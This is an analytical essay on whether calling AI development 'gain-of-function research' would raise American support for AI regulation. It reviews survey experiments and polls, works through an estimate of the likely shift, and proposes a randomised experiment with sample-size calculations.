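The clearest evidence that a message can change opinion of AI comes from an experiment on an American online panel in May 2024. A control group of 1,330 people read a one-sentence definition of AI. Another 829 people read the definition and a 426-word mock news article on AI's benefits, and 877 read the definition and a 405-word article on its risks. Both articles covered subjects such as health care, jobs, public safety and education. Everyone then answered questions on seven-point scales. The table shows how much each article changed the average answer compared with the control group.

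| Question | Article on benefits | Article on risks |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI be good for jobs, health care, safety, education and quality of life? | +0.40 | −0.80 |
| Do the benefits outweigh the risks? | +0.24 | −0.67 |
| Do you support further development? | +0.24 | −0.67 |
| How important is federal regulation? | No significant change | +0.21 |

The warning had a larger effect than the good news on every question. But it shifted support for regulation by only a slight 0.21 points on a 1-to-7 scale, less than a third as much as it shifted support for development. Making people more pessimistic about AI is evidently easier than making them want more government control of it, and an advocate who tries to transfer hostility from virology to AI is trying to do both.

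The article on risks also lowered readers' trust in science in general by 0.22 points and raised by 0.31 points their agreement that scientists should understand all the problems before releasing more AI applications. The article on benefits changed neither attitude.

The effects were probably larger than they would be in ordinary life because the researchers presented only one side, asked their questions straight after the article and excluded anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on it. Each article also combined many arguments, so nobody can tell which ones worked.

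Shorter messages have much less effect. In a national survey experiment described in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman and colleagues, 2021), some people saw one sentence about AI solving the world's problems and others saw one about its dangers, including the end of humanity. Support for developing AI was 59% after the hopeful sentence, 55% after the frightening one, and 58% among people who saw neither. Some participants also saw pictures, such as menacing AIs from films, which made no difference to their opinions.

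A label like "gain-of-function research for computers" is much closer in length to one sentence than to a 400-word article, so an advocate who relies on the label alone should expect a shift of a few points at most. The result for the film images suggests that a frightening association needs an argument to go with it.

In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) tested messages about AI's effect on the environment on 2,142 Americans, and the positive message lowered support for regulation. Good news about AI had no such effect in the May 2024 experiment. The two experiments covered different topics, so their results don't contradict each other, but an industry campaign on the right topic could undo some of an advocate's work.

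Wilson, a campaigner for stricter rules who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, gave each of 100 Americans one of four short texts on catastrophic risk. One text explained superintelligence through an analogy with a young businessperson. The others presented experts' opinions, an argument about machines pursuing their goals too literally, and a story in which people gradually lose control. Afterwards, 79% said they were more concerned and about 80% more supportive of federal regulation.

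These numbers are much too high. Participants reported how much they thought the text had changed them, and people who have just read a warning know which answer the questioner hopes for. Wilson had no control group, and 20 of the 100 participants were friends and family. Of those who read the analogy, 52% said they had become moderately or much more concerned, but its effect didn't differ significantly from that of the plainer arguments. With about 25 readers per text, only a large difference would have been significant.

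Wilson also reports from private conversations that doubters often changed their minds after hearing that worldwide concern had helped reduce the danger from nuclear technology. This is only an anecdote, but it suggests that comparisons can encourage people as well as frighten them, here by giving an example of public pressure that worked. Gain-of-function research might now offer a similar example, since campaigners against it got a federal funding ban in July 2026.

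FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes a larger effort to find good metaphors for AI, using interviews, group discussions and three survey experiments with 7,867 American adults. In the interviews, researchers tried comparing AI to an amplifier, steroids, a telescope, a film plot, a credit score, a rigged game and a saw that cuts grooves. Nearly all of these metaphors addressed a different worry, that AI picks up bias from its data. Steroids come nearest to gain-of-function research because they also strengthen something while doing harm, but the metaphor is about AI strengthening society's prejudice. None of the seven involves a pandemic, a nuclear weapon or a laboratory accident.

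Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages about several dangers of AI on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people, and those about existential risk did worst in every demographic group. The researchers, who want the public to press for AI rules, argue that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to engage with dangers they have never experienced.

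They are also sceptical about the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement, which put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It drew heavy press coverage, but they find little sign that it made the public more interested in regulation. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low, and searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until stories about suicides linked to chatbots appeared in August 2025.

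That statement ranked AI among other dangers and didn't liken AI companies to virologists, so its failure to excite the public doesn't directly test the gain-of-function comparison. None of these AI experiments appear to have used the gain-of-function label either.

The argument about experience could even favour a comparison with viruses. Trippenbach and colleagues think that campaigners against nuclear weapons succeeded partly because many people remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War. Nearly everyone alive today remembers COVID-19, so a warning about AI that recalls the pandemic could draw on people's own experience in a way that talk of superintelligence can't. But people lived through the disease and the lockdowns, and only those who believe that gain-of-function research caused the pandemic would connect those memories to the research.

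### The label or a plain description

An advocate who compares AI development to virology can either use the term "gain-of-function research" or describe that research as making a virus more dangerous to see what happens.

The best argument for the name is that it brings a particular story to mind. People who believe the pandemic began with a leak from a Wuhan lab remember experts who said their work was safe and necessary, officials who defended them, and the catastrophe that followed. A plain description of an experiment leaves out the catastrophe, but the words "gain of function" remind these people of the whole story faster than an explanation could.

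The name also points to an existing policy that lawmakers could use as a model for banning dangerous AI. The July 2026 policy on virology lists seven prohibited outcomes and provides for independent review of doubtful cases. Lawmakers could similarly define dangerous AI by listing abilities that AI systems must not have. The means of enforcement would be harder to copy, because private investors pay for most advanced AI.

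However, the name "gain-of-function" works only on people who know it, and they have the firmest opinions of Fauci. A plain description requires no prior knowledge, and the 2017 survey suggests it can also persuade, since disapproval rose by 16 points after people read about the research. Similarly, FrameWorks Institute reports that in a pilot with 250 people, reading a one-sentence definition of AI improved their understanding of it.

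The name can also bring partisan hostility into the debate over AI. *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study of public opinion in North America, which found that beliefs about AI's economic effects already tend to follow political divisions. The researchers think politicians could easily exploit this. A phrase that makes Republicans think of Fauci's guilt and Democrats think of his persecution would give each side a reason to judge AI regulation by who proposes it. Similarly, in YouGov's experiment with an invented law, voters took their view from the party they heard supported it.

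People who trust scientists may be the most likely to take offence. The label implies that a whole profession endangered the world and then hid it, which many of them consider slander. Advocates would also find it hard to succeed without these people. *Trust, experience, and innovation* (Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen, 2025) found that general trust in science is one of the main things associated with how Americans feel about the dangers of AI.

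The comparison could weaken trust in warnings about AI, even among people who like it. Many of the best-known warnings about advanced AI come from AI scientists, whom advocates usually want the public to believe. Someone who has just heard that experts can't be trusted about viruses may reasonably wonder why experts should be trusted about AI. Advocates can answer that the people giving the warnings have no product to defend, but the label alone doesn't convey that.

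The analogy also puts off specialists. Someone who uses "gain of function" as a term of abuse looks ignorant to virologists who use it in its broad sense. This matters much more when a virologist is advising a committee than it does at a rally.

A plain description takes longer than a label and can be just as slanted. "Creating a pandemic virus" describes the worst possible result of a small number of experiments, and a virologist could fairly object to it. Some listeners will also think of Wuhan and Fauci when they hear about viruses in laboratories, whatever the wording. The description still seems better for a mixed audience, because listeners who don't make that connection can judge the comparison on its merits. The label makes more sense for conservative audiences who already know and resent the story.

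It is also possible that neither the gain-of-function label nor a plain description of the virus research helps an argument about AI. An advocate who has to explain the virus experiments first could instead spend that time on AI. To find out, researchers would have to give one group the argument alone, a second group the argument with the label, and a third group the argument with the description.

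The groups would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* between two groups in the share *p* who give a particular answer, researchers need about 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × *p*(1 − *p*)/*d*² people in each. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false positive to 5%, and the 0.84 sets the 80% chance of detection. If *p* is about a half and the label shifts it by five percentage points, each group needs about 1,570 people, or roughly 4,700 across three groups.

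## How far attitudes to AI regulation could move

Most Americans already want stricter rules for AI, so comparing it with gain-of-function research could persuade few more people. In an October 2026 survey of 2,980 adults, 76% thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI (Agsten and Bruine de Bruin, 2026, *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI*). The share was 86% among Democrats, 68% among Republicans and 73% among people who use AI every day.

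The comparison could still help an advocate if it made people care more about a view they already hold, but polls that only count supporters would not show this effect.

### What the pollsters asked

Pollsters have often asked about the pace of AI rather than about laws. In an AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research poll of 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September 2026, 64% thought AI was developing too fast, a view held by 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Another 27% thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it too slow (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

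People can want AI regulated without thinking it is moving too fast, and vice versa. Republicans seem more worried about the lack of rules than about speed, since 68% of them thought in October that the government was doing too little to regulate AI, while only 54% thought a few weeks earlier that AI was moving too fast.

The AP-NORC result resembles that of an earlier poll that made it easier to answer "not sure". Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) found that in February 2026, 63% of adults thought AI was advancing too quickly, 19% thought the pace was about right, 2% thought it was too slow and 16% weren't sure. In the AP-NORC poll, almost everyone chose one of the three answers, which add up to 99%. The worried share was nearly the same in both polls, and the people who might have said "not sure" seem to have mostly chosen "about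 right". The 2021 polls on virus research showed a similar pattern, but the hostile group was only half as large.

Worry about AI has been unusually bipartisan, though that may be changing. Matt Levendusky, a political scientist at the Annenberg Public Policy Center, called the lack of polarisation on AI "particularly striking" when the parties disagree about almost everything else. In a poll from 29 May to 1 June, YouGov (2026) found that 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly, a gap of five points. By late September the gap in the AP-NORC poll was 22 points. The pollsters use different methods, so some of the increase may not be real. But President Trump had by then spoken against slowing AI development, and many Republicans may have followed him. Calling AI development "gain-of-function research", a phrase associated with Fauci, could widen the gap.

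Surveys from autumn 2025 asked about more advanced AI, and about research rather than pace. Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports a survey of 2,000 adults conducted between 29 September and 5 October. The institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, gave respondents short descriptions of the terms before asking their views. It found that 73% favoured "slow, heavily regulated" development and 12% opposed strong regulation. It also found that 64% thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it.

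The 64% who support waiting "until it is proven safe" include some who think the proof will never come and want what amounts to a ban, and others who expect engineers to produce it in a few years and want a delay.

The University of Wisconsin–Madison surveyed 2,519 adults from 7 to 16 October 2025, within days of the institute's survey, and published its report in June 2026. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) has no result on regulation. It found that 61% at least somewhat supported research involving AI and 19% opposed it. Slightly more than half (52%) supported industry funding for that research, and 47% supported federal funding. About a quarter agreed that creating AI is wrong regardless of the benefits, while half disagreed.

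If both surveys are roughly right, at least a third of American adults both supported AI research and wanted heavy regulation of AI, because 61% and 73% must overlap by at least 34 points. An advocate who likens AI companies to reckless virologists is asking these people to take a harsher view than supporting regulation requires, and some may find the comparison insulting to a field they like.

Most people also support regulation when a question says it could slow AI development. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 86% of adults wanted AI companies to have to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% were against. Gallup asked people to choose between keeping rules on AI safety and data security, even if that meant slower progress, and developing AI as quickly as possible with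 fewer rules. 9% chose speed and 11% weren't sure, which leaves about 80% for the rules.

In July and August 2025, the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation presented 1,202 adults with the argument that regulation may harm innovation. Many found it persuasive, but majorities in both parties still favoured all five proposals for domestic AI rules that the survey described. On present evidence, support for AI regulation is more widespread and better tested than the hostility to gain-of-function research that advocates would draw on by calling AI development by that name.

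### The ceiling

If 90% of people already agree with a proposal, no message can raise support by more than ten percentage points. How much further support can rise depends on which proposal pollsters ask about.

| Position | Already hold it | Do not |
|---|---|---|
| Guardrails for AI are very or somewhat important (Quinnipiac University Poll) | 91% | 9% |
| Independent experts should review the most powerful systems before release (Verasight) | 89% | 11% |
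| The government is doing too little to regulate AI (Agsten and Bruine de Bruin) | 76% | 24% |
| There should be more regulation of AI (Navigator Research) | 66% | 34% |
| Companies should stop developing powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated (Quinnipiac University Poll) | 30% | 70% |
| A ban on systems more powerful than today's is better than mandatory standards (AI Policy Institute) | 21% | 79% |

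The second row comes from Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), a July survey of 1,690 adults in which 80% also wanted the federal government to be able to block a risky system. The fourth row comes from *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published in October by Navigator Research, a progressive polling project. It found that majorities of Democrats (74%), independents (56%) and Republicans (61%) wanted more regulation.

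For the Navigator Research poll, the right-hand column includes the 12% of respondents who wanted less regulation, and a comparison with virology seems unlikely to persuade many of them. Most converts would have to come from the other 22%, who wanted about the same amount or had no view.

Support for a ban has much more room to grow. *The AI Safety Majority*, from the AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, describes a June 2026 poll in which voters chose between pairs of policies. Mandatory safety standards beat no regulation by 78% to 8%, and beat a ban on more powerful systems by 66% to 21%. The standards option mentioned preventing AI from creating bioweapons or escaping human control, so voters who feared those things could act on that fear without choosing a ban.

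The comparison with gain-of-function research might therefore help people who want a ban the most, since so few voters share their position. But it is also hardest to win converts to a ban, because a listener can accept the comparison and still reject a ban, as Borelli did.

Distrust of the regulator is another obstacle, and the ceiling figures don't account for it. A Fox News poll of registered voters, described in *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence*, found that 63% lacked faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly. In the Navigator Research poll, people could pick three bodies they would most trust to regulate AI; 48% picked independent experts outside government and the industry, and 33% picked a new federal agency. Someone who thinks federal officials paid for the Wuhan research and then lied about it could reasonably conclude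 that federal officials should not oversee AI.

### Support and priority

Support is the share of people who say they favor a policy. Priority, which political scientists call salience, is how much the issue matters to them compared with other issues. A voter may support AI regulation for years without writing to a senator or changing their vote over it.

How much people seem to care about AI regulation can depend on how a pollster asks. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Respondents rated each goal separately, so they could call everything important. Navigator Research asked people to choose the five issues that the president and Congress should focus on, and 21% included AI. Inflation and the cost of living came first with 61%, followed by jobs and the economy with 44% and health care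 with 41%.

The share of people who consider AI a leading issue has grown much faster than support for more regulation. In December 2025, 7% put AI among their top five issues. That share reached 11% in August 2026, 16% in September and 21% in early October, about level with crime and taxes. Over the same ten months, the share who wanted more regulation rose from 60% to 66%.

How high a priority the public gives AI regulation may matter more for legislation than how many people support it. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that when the public ranks an issue low, politicians and organised interests largely decide what happens, and that AI companies and their allies have the money and access to prevail. They cite the cryptocurrency industry's political success as a precedent. On this view, an advocate gains much more by getting existing supporters to act than by raising support from 70% to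 72%.

A frightening comparison could lead people to give AI higher priority even if it changed no one's position on regulation. It could also fail, because people who choose five issues have to drop one to make room for AI, and a comparison with virus research gives them no obvious reason to care less about rent. Jobs and children, the themes that Trippenbach and colleagues found most mobilising, are closer than viruses to the concerns at the top of Navigator Research's list. No one seems to have measured how an analogy affects the priority people give AI.

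### A worked estimate

A rough calculation shows how much the bare label could add to support. Four shares matter:

- *k*, the people who know the phrase "gain-of-function research"
- *h*, the people among them who are hostile to the research
- *u*, the people not yet in favour of more AI regulation
- *c*, the people who, having met the other conditions, carry their hostility over to AI and change their minds about regulation

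The largest gain is *k* × *h* × *u* × *c*. Only *k* has been measured, at 38%, the share of likely voters who called themselves familiar with gain-of-function research in May 2026. Assuming that *h* is 60%, *u* is 30% and *c* is 20%, the largest gain is 0.38 × 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.0137, or about 1.4 percentage points.

If the message explains the term, everyone who hears it knows what the research is, so *k* becomes 1. If half of them are hostile after the explanation (slightly more than the 44% who disapproved in the 2017 survey after reading about the dangers), the gain is 1 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.03, or 3 points.

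A value of 30% for *u* is reasonable, since it lies between the 24% and 34% in the October polls. Polls suggest that 60% is too high for *h*. If the Republicans, Democrats and unaffiliated voters who know the phrase had the same views as the rest of their group in YouGov's May 2025 poll, only 37% of the people who know it would want restrictions on the research and 42% would oppose them. There is no good evidence for any value of *c*. The table shows the gain in points for several values of *h* and *c*, with *u* kept at 30%.

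| Share who carry the hostility over (*c*) | Bare label, 60% hostile | Bare label, 37% hostile | Label explained, 50% hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.7 | 0.4 | 1.5 |
| 20% | 1.4 | 0.8 | 3.0 |
| 40% | 2.7 | 1.7 | 6.0 |

The bare label would add at most 6.8 points, even if every eligible listener carried the hostility over to AI (*c* = 100%), but the evidence on metaphors points to small shifts that often fade.

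An experiment on vocabulary also suggests that a label alone would change attitudes little. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave Americans several pages of writing about AI. Half of the main groups read a version that described the systems in human terms, with phrases such as "how they think", and the others read the same content in plainer technical words. The choice of words made no substantial difference to readers' views on topics such as losing control of AI or its effect on society. A separate group of 97 read articles that warned of catastrophe, one of which likened the power of AI to that of nuclear weapons, and their views did shift. An explicit argument seems to change views much more than a loaded word does, though likening AI to a hated kind of research is a less subtle change than swapping verbs.

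Multiplying the four shares assumes they are independent, so that people who know about the research and dislike it are as likely as anyone else to want more AI regulation already. They probably aren't, because a larger share of them are Republicans. Based on Navigator Research's figures for each party, about 38% of this group would not yet be in favour, compared with 34% of the public, which would make the gain about an eighth larger. But Republicans who distrust virologists and still don't want AI regulated may simply dislike regulation. That would lower *c* among the people the label is meant to reach, and could easily cancel the extra eighth.

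The calculation so far also leaves out people who know the phrase and favour the research. There are some, since a larger share of likely voters supported government funding for gain-of-function research than opposed it in June 2021. Some of them might hear the comparison as a smear and turn against AI regulation. About 70% of people who favour the research now support AI regulation and could be lost, while only the 30% or so of its opponents who don't already support regulation could be won.

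If the 40% of people familiar with gain-of-function research who aren't hostile to it all favour it, and 5% of the regulation supporters among them turn against AI regulation, support for regulation falls by 0.5 points (0.38 × 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.05). That cuts the bare label's gain from 1.4 points to 0.9, and the gain would disappear if 13% turned against regulation. With the less hostile mix that the polls suggest, the gain from persuading 20% of the hostile group would disappear if only about 8% of the regulation supporters who favour the research turned against regulation.

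A backlash of 8% may be unlikely. Most people who reject a comparison probably ignore it, and someone who wants AI regulated because of jobs or scams still has that reason after hearing a bad argument. But the net effect is small enough that nobody can be sure whether it is positive or negative.

The same calculation gives a larger number for priority, because 79% of people don't yet list AI among their five priority issues. With *k*, *h* and *c* as before, the bare label would raise the share who do by 3.6 points. The value of *c* is even more of a guess here, because the listener has to drop another issue to add AI.

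### An experiment that would settle it

To replace these guesses, researchers would assign people at random to one of four versions of a short message in favour of AI regulation. All four would contain the same argument, for instance that companies are building systems they may not be able to control. They would differ only in the comparison:

1. No comparison.
2. The bare label: building such systems is gain-of-function research.
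3. The label explained: the same sentence, with a clause explaining that in gain-of-function research scientists make viruses more dangerous in order to study them.
4. A plain description: building such systems is like making a virus more dangerous in order to study it.

The difference between the bare label and no comparison would show how the phrase affects the public today. The difference between the plain description and no comparison would show whether the analogy itself helps. The difference between the explained label and the plain description would show whether the name helps or hurts once everyone understands it, which is what an advocate choosing words most needs to know.

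Measuring support for regulation takes more than a yes-or-no question because so many people already say yes. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of public preferences in several countries, measured agreement that "AI requires regulation" on a scale from 1 to 7, as a baseline before its experimental material. Such a scale would show movement from mild to strong agreement. Researchers should also use the AI Policy Institute's choice between standards and a ban and, to measure priority, Navigator Research's list of five issues.

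They would also need to know beforehand who is familiar with gain-of-function research and who dislikes it. Asking just before the message would remind everyone of the subject, including the group meant to hear no comparison, so it would be better to ask a week or two earlier, in a survey that covers many other things. They could then measure *k*, *h* and *u* directly and estimate *c* from the result, along with any backlash.

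All respondents should answer the main questions again three or four weeks later, because a shift in opinion can fade within a month, as the shift on the laboratory leak did in 2023.

The obstacle is the number of participants needed. By the usual sample-size formula, with support at 70%, each group needs about 3.36/*d*² people to detect a difference of *d*. That is about 3,700 people per group (15,000 in all) to detect the explained label's 3-point difference, and about 18,000 per group (72,000 in all) to detect the bare label's 1.4-point difference. If a quarter of participants don't come back for the follow-up, researchers would have to recruit a third more.

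An experiment with 15,000 people is practical. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) describes one from August 2025 that recruited 12,988 participants online to compare the persuasiveness of AI systems and people. An experiment with 72,000 is probably out of reach for a question this narrow. The smaller experiment could test whether the explained label or the plain description works about as well as the estimate suggests. It could also show that the bare label adds less than about 3 points, but it couldn't distinguish a 1.4-point effect from no effect.

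One way to need fewer people is to ask about regulation both before and after the message, as Hou and colleagues did with views of AI. If the correlation between the two answers is *r*, the required number is multiplied by about 1 − *r*², so a correlation of 0.8 would reduce the 18,000 to about 6,500. But people like to be consistent, so some may repeat their first answer when they would otherwise have changed it. Hou and colleagues reduced this problem by using different questions on the same subject before and after.

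The other way is to recruit only people who know the phrase and dislike the research. Under the assumptions above, the bare label would raise support among them by 0.3 × 0.2, or 6 points, because the sample leaves out everyone the label can't affect. Detecting 6 points takes only about 930 people per group. Researchers would have to screen around 4,100 people to fill each group, but screening takes two short questions. They would also need a matching sample of people who know the phrase and favour the research, since any backlash would be among them.
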